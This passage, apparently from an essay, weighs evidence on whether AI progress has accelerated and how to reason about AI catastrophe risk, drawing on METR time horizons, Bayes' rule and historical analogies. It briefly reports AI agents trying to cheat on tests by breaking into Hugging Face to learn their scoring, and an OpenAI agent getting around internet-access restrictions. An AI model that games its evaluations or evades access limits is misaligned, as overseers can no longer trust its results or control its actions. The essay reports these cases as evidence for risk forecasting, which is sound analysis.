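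For each indicator, the lab simulates the range of values that would be normal if the series had stayed around its 2010 level. A current value in the top 5% of that range counts as strong evidence of transformation, one in the next 15% as mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20% as evidence against. In July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence of transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

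Chance alone would put two or three of the 12 indicators in the mild or strong groups, so six is more than expected, though many of the indicators overlap. But the strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in companies' assets. The lab describes both as continuing a long upward trend, which its rule counts as evidence by design. These two series are like the east lake. They were rising long before modern AI, so they are little evidence that AI has changed anything. Output growth and productivity growth, which should rise above trend if the claim is true, were both neutral.

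### Has AI progress sped up?

AI companies and testers track measures that change much faster. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests which of the tasks an AI model can complete. The model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that it completes half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for the first four models below. The estimate for the last model comes from METR's November 2026 update, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

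| Model | Released | Time horizon | Months per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | About 4 |

The horizon has grown faster since around 2024, at a fairly steady rate. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series from 2019 and 89 days from 2024. Faisal reports 3.6 months, or about 110 days, in the November update. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and doubling every 110 days multiplies it by 10. So a horizon of a working week is a new high on the trend since 2024, and doesn't show another speedup.

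METR's original report suggested a break in the trend based on only six models. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* rightly calls that early estimate pretty speculative. An analyst can make a noisy but steady trend appear to speed up by starting the measurement where the line gets steepest. Suppose a steady series has a 5% chance of looking unusually fast from any one starting date. If an analyst can choose among ten dates, and the results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will look like a break. Real measurement windows overlap, which lowers the figure, but it is still well above 5%. The claim became credible because METR kept 2024 as the starting date and later models also improved at the faster rate.

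In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI takes a more formal approach. It fits several curves, some of which accelerate, to the older data and checks which best predicts the data it left out. Three of four measures show strong evidence of acceleration: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group thinks the cause is reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

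On another page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch puts the break in its index at April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterwards. It has kept rising at about that pace, from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra 13 months later. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several months after April 2024, but a break fitted to so few points could easily be off by that much.

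METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has almost doubled since October 2025 may point to another break in the trend. thezvi explains that the public models alone could also fit a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. But Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR could also see three better models that Anthropic hadn't released, and those make a single step hard to believe.

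Anthropic had also defined a dramatic acceleration in advance, using two conditions that Cotra (2026) quotes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and the cause must plausibly be AI and not extra computing power. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently" meet them. METR's full range, from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, includes values well below 2, so Cotra's conclusion may be premature.

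Anthropic's apparent break from trend is compatible with a steady Epoch index. The speed-up looks smaller when METR includes other companies' models, and one company can speed up partly by catching up with its rivals. There is good evidence that Anthropic is progressing faster than before, but much weaker evidence that the best public models are improving faster. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but that would require a further break in which the speed-up itself grows, and one year of faster progress is little evidence of that.

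The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks hacking ability in a separate series. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the newest models were above the trend since 2024. Those few points could be the start of a break from the trend or a one-time jump, and only results from later models can show which.

### When the measure stops working

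If the warden's gauge is 8 metres long, it will show 8 metres whether the water is at 8 or 12. METR had this problem in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the model's limits. Lee reports that the confidence interval for METR's 12-hour estimate ran from 5 hours to 66, a 13-fold range that equals over a year of progress at the current pace.

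Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was only slightly above the trend and well within the interval. Its 12 hours had looked like an acceleration at the time because GPT-5.2 had reached 6 hours just two months earlier. On the stricter measure of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, Opus 4.6 was on the trend or slightly below it. By May, METR was warning that its tests could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which raised that limit somewhat.

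A score can also rise without an improvement in the ability it is supposed to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the result. Tests also consist mostly of tasks that computers can check. Models may also try to cheat on a test, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did when they tried to find out how theirs was scored.

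Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that it timed a small and biased sample of people. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work. Its tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences.

How much these faults matter depends on the claim. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every time horizon would be double its true value, so a model with a measured horizon of 12 hours would really have one of 6 hours. But the doubling time would be the same, because halving every number in a series doesn't change how fast it grows. Witkin's criticisms are therefore a better reason to doubt that AI can do a week of real work than to doubt the break in 2024. They would also cast doubt on the break if the error grew with task length, which is possible, since long jobs usually involve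 more of what the tests leave out.

METR's own experiments show how much a model's benchmark score can differ from its effect on people's work. In early 2025, when the best models could complete hour-long tasks about half the time, METR let experienced programmers use AI on some of their tasks and not on others. They took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) reported in February that, in a later study, returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but the true gain could be much higher because the programmers and tasks missing from the study may be the ones that AI helps most.

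The November update also included tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The tasks that AI completes in practice are much shorter than those on METR's chart. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend.

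Naam's data are important evidence because they come from real work, but they cover a short period, and staff choose what to give the AI. If staff hand over messier jobs as the models improve, the success rate can stay flat while the models get better. The data are a good reason not to read "a working week" on METR's chart as a week of any employee's work, but they don't show that the faster progress since 2024 was an illusion.

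## How strong the evidence must be

People who accept the same mechanism, prototype or trend can still end up far apart. Where someone should end up depends on how strong the evidence is and on where they started. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent collapse. The median sceptic put it at 0.12% and the median worried expert at 20%. How strong would the evidence have to be to raise the sceptic's estimate to 20%?

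- A chance of 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832.
- A chance of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.
- 832 ÷ 4 = 208.

So the evidence would have to be 208 times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That is much stronger than the thorough ground survey, which only doubled the odds for the council's road. But ordinary evidence can be this strong. If a medical test detects 90% of infections and gives a false alarm in 0.4% of healthy people, a positive result is 225 times as probable in an infected person as in a healthy one.

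Some of the gap may come from the choice of reference class rather than from evidence about AI. Freitas-Groff's reference classes gave starting estimates for extinction that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The odds, 1 to 9,999 and 1 to 5, differ by a factor of about 2,000, nearly ten times the gap between the sceptics and the worried experts in the study. If two people started from these estimates and both saw evidence that multiplied their odds by 208, one would move to 2% and the other to 98%.

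### Adding up modest evidence

Several weaker pieces of evidence can replace a single piece with a ratio of 208, because their ratios multiply if the pieces are independent, meaning that no two could be wrong for the same reason. Five such pieces with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 243, which would raise the sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to about 23%.

Suppose the warden wants to know whether a lake is about to overflow, and a gauge is three times as likely to read "high" when it is about to overflow as when it isn't. If five independent gauges all read "high", the odds of an overflow are multiplied by 243. Reading one gauge five times is much less useful. If there is a 10% chance that the gauge has stuck at "high", there is at least a 10% chance that every reading will be "high" even when the lake is low. Her readings therefore can't multiply the odds by more than 10, however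 many she takes.

Pieces of evidence about AI often share a source. METR's time horizon, Epoch's index and the mathematics tests all began to rise faster around 2024, but they cover many of the same models, mostly on tasks that a computer can check. All three would have sped up even if companies had only got better at training models for such tasks, so together they are little stronger as evidence than one alone. Official productivity figures are more independent, and in July 2026 they were neutral.

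### A mechanism that is probably unreal

A forecaster who doubts a mechanism can also work out the risk with and without it and take an average, weighted by how likely each case is:

P = q × h + (1 − q) × b

The forecaster's estimate is P = qh + (1 − q)b, where q is the chance that the new mechanism is real, h is the risk if it is, and b is the base rate, which applies otherwise. Suppose the base rate is 0.1%, the mechanism has a 10% chance of being real, and the risk would be 10% if it were. Then P is 1% + 0.09%, or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the base rate. The mechanism accounts for more than 90% of the estimate, even though the forecaster thinks it probably isn't real.

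The formula helps locate a disagreement. Suppose a sceptic with the same base rate puts the risk at 0.12%. If he agrees that the risk would be 10% with a real mechanism, he must be 99.8% sure that the mechanism is not real. If he gives the mechanism a 10% chance of being real, he must think a real mechanism would raise the risk to only about 0.3%. Different evidence bears on each of these opinions.

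Anyone can invent a mechanism and claim it has a 10% chance of being real. A forecaster can guard against this by applying her standard to past claims. If she would have given 10% to each of 50 earlier mechanisms, and none turned out to be real, then either she was too generous or something with a 0.5% chance happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that no model can be used to calculate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, so a forecaster who allows for error is guessing. They are right that q is a judgment, but an auditor who uses the base rate alone is also making a judgment, and a more extreme one, by assuming that q is zero.

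Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep rough estimates of AI risk out of policy. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that there is no alternative to such estimates when people can't avoid a choice, because doing nothing is also a choice. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it, also without large statistical trials to rely on.

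If a rough estimate of 1% is enough to justify action, a wild claim might justify it too, as long as the stakes are high enough. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises an astronomically large reward. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Even the sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 800, and few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing. This is a good reply if these estimates are meaningful, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

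### When the reassuring calculation is wrong

The same formula applies to calculations that something is safe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

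Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, assuming its argument is sound. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, the real risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when a lot is at stake. In 1954 American bomb designers expected a test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers' model had left out most of what one ingredient, lithium-7, would do.

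Before the RHIC particle collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that it had less than a two in a billion chance per year of creating "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

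The case for the collider's safety turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth having survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays, but if the Earth hadn't survived, nobody would be here to notice. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and estimated that the risk was less than one in a trillion per year.

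*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about the Large Hadron Collider. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster involving black holes, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty could just as well lower a middling estimate, but argue that an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower very high estimates. Suppose a worried expert has an argument that gives a 99% chance of catastrophe. She thinks the argument has a 70% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 5% without it. Her estimate should be about 71%.

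Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. The reply is that dropping a pencil could not plausibly do so, which means that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out.

Independent arguments can make a low estimate of risk more trustworthy, because if one fails, the others still stand. For the collider in Geneva, Mangano and Steven Giddings argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. Even if they were stable and had no charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

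The least certain number is the risk if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what this risk is for a collider. It amounts to the estimate someone would have made without the argument, so the forecaster again has to look for a reference class.

### Do extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence?

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", but the idea is much older. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1748 that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who did much to develop Bayes' rule, also held that stranger events need stronger proof.

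The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is correct as arithmetic. If a claim starts at odds of 1 to a million, bringing it to even odds takes evidence that is a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. But the evidence itself does not have to be rare or dramatic, though people often take the maxim to mean that it does.

Ordinary evidence can easily overcome a tiny prior. Suppose a lottery draws six numbers out of 49, which allows about 14 million results, and a newspaper reports six numbers as the winners. Before anyone read the paper, that result had a 1 in 14 million chance. If the paper prints a wrong result 1% of the time, and every wrong result is equally likely, it had a 99% chance of printing these six numbers if they won, and a chance of 1% divided by 14 million if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.4 billion,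 and a reader can be 99% sure of the result.

Laplace showed when this works and when it doesn't. Imagine a witness who tells the truth nine times out of ten. He watches someone draw one ticket from 1,000 numbered tickets and says it was number 79. If he is equally likely to name any of the wrong numbers when he isn't telling the truth, there is a 90% chance that he is right. Then he watches someone draw a ball from an urn with 999 black balls and one white one, and says it was white. Now the chance that he is right is under 1%:

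- White ball, true report: 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9 in 10,000
- Black ball, false report: 999/1,000 × 1/10 = 999 in 10,000

Drawing a particular ticket from 1,000 and drawing the only white ball from an urn with 999 black ones both have a 1 in 1,000 chance. But someone who misreports the ticket could name any of 999 wrong numbers, while someone who misreports a black ball can only say it was white. So the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence applies when mistakes would often produce that particular claim.

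A prediction of catastrophe is weak evidence on its own, because people have made many that came to nothing. The extra heat that some laboratories measured from cold fusion was also weak evidence, because faulty measurements often show extra heat. The Wright brothers' flight was much stronger evidence. There are very few ways for a machine that can't fly to cover 852 feet through the air in front of witnesses, so one morning was enough to show that theirs could.

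### Is this century special?

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the maxim to our own time. In 2019 he asked whether we are living at the most influential time in history, by which he meant roughly the time when a person's resources can do the most good. His argument against it goes something like this:

1. Humanity may have a very long future.
2. Before looking at the evidence, we should think our century no more likely than any other to be the most influential.
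3. So the claim that it is the most influential has a tiny prior. If there are 10,000 centuries, the prior is 1 in 10,000.
4. The arguments that our century is special aren't strong enough to overcome this, especially as people easily persuade themselves that their own time matters most.

On these figures, it would take evidence with a ratio of about 10,000 to reach even odds.

In a series of essays in 2021, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI might make ours the most important century, and that the burden of proof was lighter than MacAskill suggested. Even without any argument about AI, we know that we live at a strange time. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, far faster than in most of history. If it grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, and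 our galaxy probably has fewer atoms than that. So growth at this rate can last for only a small part of a long history.

This weakens the third step. If the most important century is likely to fall in the period of fast growth, it is one of about 80 candidates, and the evidence needs a ratio of about 80 instead of 10,000. But that condition is very uncertain. MacAskill also argued that knowledge keeps growing, so people in a later, calmer period might know much better how to influence the future.

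Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, questioned the second step because he thought the prior should favour early centuries over late ones. Suppose each century has a 1% chance of an event that permanently settles humanity's future, such as extinction. Then the first century has a 1% chance of being the decisive one. The thousandth has a chance of about 1 in 2 million, because the 999 centuries before it would all have to pass without such an event.

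Calling one view extraordinary doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. Someone who thinks our century is ordinary also has to explain how growth will end, and Karnofsky argues that every possible answer is strange, because growth either leads to a civilisation far larger than ours or stops and perhaps never returns. He seems right that the idea of an unusually important century deserves investigation, but that is far from showing that AI will cause a catastrophe in it.

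### Arguments with many steps

Even strong evidence for each step of an argument may leave the conclusion improbable, because the doubts multiply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used this to argue in 2023 that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost was unlikely to arrive by 2043. They estimated the probability of ten steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

| Step | Probability |
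|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns to do jobs faster than people learn them | 40% |
| An AI as capable as a person costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't cause too long a delay | 70% |
| AI systems don't cause one themselves | 90% |
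| War doesn't cause one | 70% |
| Pandemics don't cause one | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't cause one | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. They looked for two mistakes that would make it too low. One would be to overlook other routes to the same result, but they argued that their steps are generic and don't assume any particular algorithm. The other would be to forget that each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. They had allowed for this by assuming, for instance, that companies would build factories much faster once AGI was near, and that war would be more likely because rival countries would feel threatened.

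Their defence is reasonable, but not every step is clearly necessary. They included robots because few jobs that pay more than $25 an hour are done entirely on a computer, and they told readers who disagreed to set that step's probability to 100%. That change alone raises the total probability to about 0.7%.

Steps that share a cause are a bigger problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology is easy, in which case each of ten steps has a 98% chance of success, and otherwise each has a 62% chance. Each step has an 80% chance overall, but all ten have a 41% chance of succeeding, compared with 11% if the steps were independent. A forecaster who properly allowed for this would give later steps higher probabilities, since each earlier success would be a sign that the technology is easy.

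People who estimate an event's chance by multiplying the probabilities of its stages often don't raise the later probabilities enough to reflect success in the earlier stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican nominee for president, and calculated that at 50% each his chance was about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but getting through each stage was a sign that he could get through the next.

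In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, the steps for cost and for chips both depend on how much computing an AGI needs. They thought matching the brain's computing in 2023 would have cost at least $250,000 an hour and taken about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips. They considered it equally likely that an AGI would need much more or much less computing than a brain.

Some of today's AI models write software that would take a person days, and no company could serve millions of customers if each customer tied up 100,000 chips. So some skilled work clearly needs far less computing than the paper assumed a brain uses. If the same were true of all work, and an AGI needed a ten-thousandth of a brain's computing or less, the probability for the cost step would rise from 16% to about 98% on the paper's own hardware figures. If a million wafers (the discs that factories cut into chips) were then enough,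 its probability for the chips and power step would be 86%. With the two software steps treated as certain, the total would be about 19%. This shows how much one uncertain quantity can change a product of ten probabilities. It isn't a forecast, because nobody knows whether the rest of human work can be automated with so little computing.

The supply of chips has also grown faster than they expected. Nvidia was selling about $4 billion of data-centre equipment a quarter in early 2023, and they thought it would be aggressive to assume its recent growth of 50% a year would continue. Fortune reported sales of $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, so sales have more than doubled each year on average. Part of that growth comes from higher prices, so the number of chips has grown by less. They also doubted that one company could easily raise $100 billion for a speculative technology. Amazon alone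 plans to invest about $220 billion in 2026, though not all of it is for AI.

Deliberate delay now looks more likely. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and paused more broadly in September, after one of its agents got around restrictions on its internet access. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for the industry to pace itself. Pauses of a few weeks matter little to a deadline in 2043, but long ones could matter a lot. It is too early to judge the steps about war, pandemics and depression.

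People worried about AI also multiply the probabilities of separate steps. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith divided the argument that power-seeking AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He thought it 65% likely that people would be able to build the relevant kind of system by then and gave the other premises between 40% and 95%, for a product of about 5%. His premises can also share causes. For example, if AI systems are very hard to control, failures are more likely and people are less likely to recover from them. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

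## A new technology does not imply a new outcome

Carlsmith gave each step of his argument for an AI catastrophe its own probability. Most people who argue about AI don't separate the steps. Some go straight from the newness of the technology to disaster, and others go from the failure of earlier alarms to the view that AI will change little. It's easy to run together these four claims:

1. The technology is new.
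2. It can do things that nothing could do before.
3. Its effects on society are new in kind.
4. Those effects will be a catastrophe.

A technology can work in a new way without doing much that is new, do something new without changing society much, or change society without causing a catastrophe. LED bulbs make light in a new way but do much the same job as the old bulbs. Concorde could carry passengers from London to New York in about three and a half hours, which no other airliner has done, but few people could afford a ticket, and it stopped flying in 2003 without having changed much. Railways changed society but weren't a catastrophe. For example, railway timetables pushed British towns to give up their own local times and adopt a shared one.

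Each claim also has its own reference class. For new capabilities, a forecaster can use the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied, of which 12 had a large, robust jump. Effects that are new in kind usually come from general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which change most of the economy. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed only 24 such technologies, starting with the domestication of plants. No technology has yet caused human extinction or a permanent collapse.

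Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the next AI systems will have radically new abilities, a 20% chance that such abilities would change society in a new way, and a 5% chance that such a change would be catastrophic. She should put the risk of catastrophe at 0.5%. If tests then prove that the systems have the abilities, her estimate doubles to 1%. The tests can't raise it further unless they also change her other two figures, as they might if they showed that the systems were good at evading control. This is how sceptics and worried experts could both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90% and still disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe.

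### Right about the technology, wrong about the money

Investors in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s were right that trains would transform travel. The length of line in use more than doubled between 1845 and 1850, but railway shares lost about two thirds of their value over the same period. Companies had built competing lines between the same towns, and many lines cost more and carried less traffic than planned.

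People who bought internet shares in early 2000 were right that the internet would change the world, but the Nasdaq index, which contained most of those shares, fell by 78% over the next two and a half years. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90%, and someone who bought them at their 1999 peak took about ten years to break even.

The companies that laid optical fibre in the late 1990s even got the growth in demand roughly right. The researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that internet traffic was doubling about once a year, fast enough to grow a thousandfold in ten years. Some people in the industry greatly overstated this growth, claiming that traffic was doubling every 100 days.

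The build-out failed because supply grew even faster than traffic. Engineers had learned to send many colours of light down a single fibre, each carrying its own data. Suppose a network starts out full, and over four years traffic grows 16-fold, the amount of fibre grows fivefold, and new equipment lets each fibre carry 20 times as much. Capacity has grown 100-fold, so 84% of it is idle and prices collapse. If traffic keeps doubling every year, it will fill the network in less than three years, but a company that borrowed to build it has to pay interest until then. Two of the biggest builders, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002.

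AI could follow the same path. Warren and Gildea point out that, as in past busts, investors can buy shares in companies that work only on AI. A crash in those shares would be weak evidence that AI won't change society, just as the crash of 2000 was weak evidence that the internet wouldn't.

### Nuclear weapons without nuclear war

Nuclear weapons made it possible for the first time for a single bomb to destroy a city and for two countries to wreck each other within hours. Many people expected a nuclear war. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said that if the arms race continued, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

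This record is good evidence against some views and weak evidence against others. Two rival countries have had the bomb since 1949, or for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war had been the same every year, these would be the chances of getting through that period without one:

| Risk of nuclear war each year | Chance of no war in 77 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

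Snow's near-certainty that war would come looks badly wrong. But the record is only twice as probable at a risk of 0.1% a year as at 1%, so it is weak evidence for the lower figure over the higher one. At 1% a year, war would still be more likely than not over the next 70 years.

The record could also be misleading, because some wars would leave nobody to write about them. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a 5% risk of nuclear war every year. After 77 years, about 19 of them have had no war. If every war kills everyone on the planet, only those 19 still have historians, all of whom report that there has been no war. But if only one war in ten kills everyone, about 680 planets still have historians, and only 3% of those planets have had no war. Researchers mostly expect that a nuclear war would leave survivors, so the long peace is evidence that the risk has not been very high.

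Our survival is harder to interpret as evidence about dangers that would kill everyone. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces 50 marksmen, hears them all fire, and finds that he is still alive. He could not have observed his own death, but he would be right to suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, our survival may be some evidence that past technologies weren't very likely to kill us all, though philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning goes.

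People survive near misses and can report them. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Incidents like this suggest that nuclear war was avoided partly by luck. A sceptic can fairly cite the absence of nuclear war since 1945 against anyone who is certain that AI will end in disaster, but it is a poor reason to dismiss a risk of 1% a year.

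### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known argument that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says they aren't sceptics about AI and expect it to transform the world over decades, not months or years. They accept that AI has new capabilities, but think its effects will be gradual and people can keep control of it.

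The economic part of their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. New AI methods affect society only after companies turn them into products and people use those products.
2. Making a reliable product is slow when mistakes are costly, because developers have to test it in the real world.
3. People and organisations take a long time to change how they work.
4. Safety concerns and regulation slow down the riskiest uses most.
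5. So even a sudden leap in AI's abilities would have gradual effects.

For the second premise, they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars also improved through practice, but it took more than two decades because they had to practise on real roads, where a mistake can kill someone.

Their example for the third is the electric factory. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners saw little benefit from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed their workers.

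In one review of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, in order to make decisions about them, most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why caution makes sense. It did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of the facts it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help catch a case before the doctor does.

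These premises fit the history of general-purpose technologies well. The weak point is that people had to fit each of those technologies into their own work, and the critics argue that AI will need less of this.

### Replies from people who expect faster change

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over research. It argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious ones, determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may avoid complicated sepsis software, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Their hospitals didn't need to buy anything, because a chatbot is general and humanlike enough that a doctor can consult it as he would a colleague.

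Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that such figures count trivial uses along with serious ones. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Both sides seem to be describing real behaviour, but they disagree about whether casual use by many people will soon become heavy use.

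The AI Futures Project also rejects the lesson from self-driving cars. It argues that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars' two decades of practice reflect how poorly today's AI learns from experience, and that future systems may learn faster. That's a fair reply, but it depends on an improvement that hasn't happened yet.

It mainly argues that adoption by ordinary firms doesn't matter much at first. It expects AI companies to speed up their research with their own systems, which they can do without approval from, say, a hospital board. In 2025 it expected a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that better technical design can't remove obstacles in the outside world, such as laws or the need to run experiments. But they admit in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive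 self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, goes a little further and defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" such as recursive self-improvement. He still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

### An AI that can do the whole job

A tractor does part of a farmer's job and a spreadsheet does part of an accountant's, but a person still has to do the rest, which limits how much the tool can change. When machines took over much of the physical work, people moved to mental work. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, asks what would be left for people once AI does the mental work too. It points out that Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI, and doubts that anyone would call such a system normal.

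Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will do whatever AI doesn't. When a task becomes automatic, its price falls, and the remaining tasks become the valuable ones. Besides driving, for example, a truck driver inspects the truck, secures the load and deals with customers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using.

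Every technology so far has brought slow gains, but each also left plenty of work that only people could do. An AI that could do all of a worker's tasks, including the checking, would remove the cause of the slow gains, which is a relevant reason to treat it as an exception. Laws that require a human signature and customers who prefer a person would still limit it, though not in the way earlier tools were limited. History can't settle whether AI will be an exception, so the evidence has to come from work that AI is already doing.

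### What AI had changed by 2026

Software is the best place to look, since AI has gone furthest there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because many of the developers who seemed not to be using AI were probably using it privately. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, had these results:

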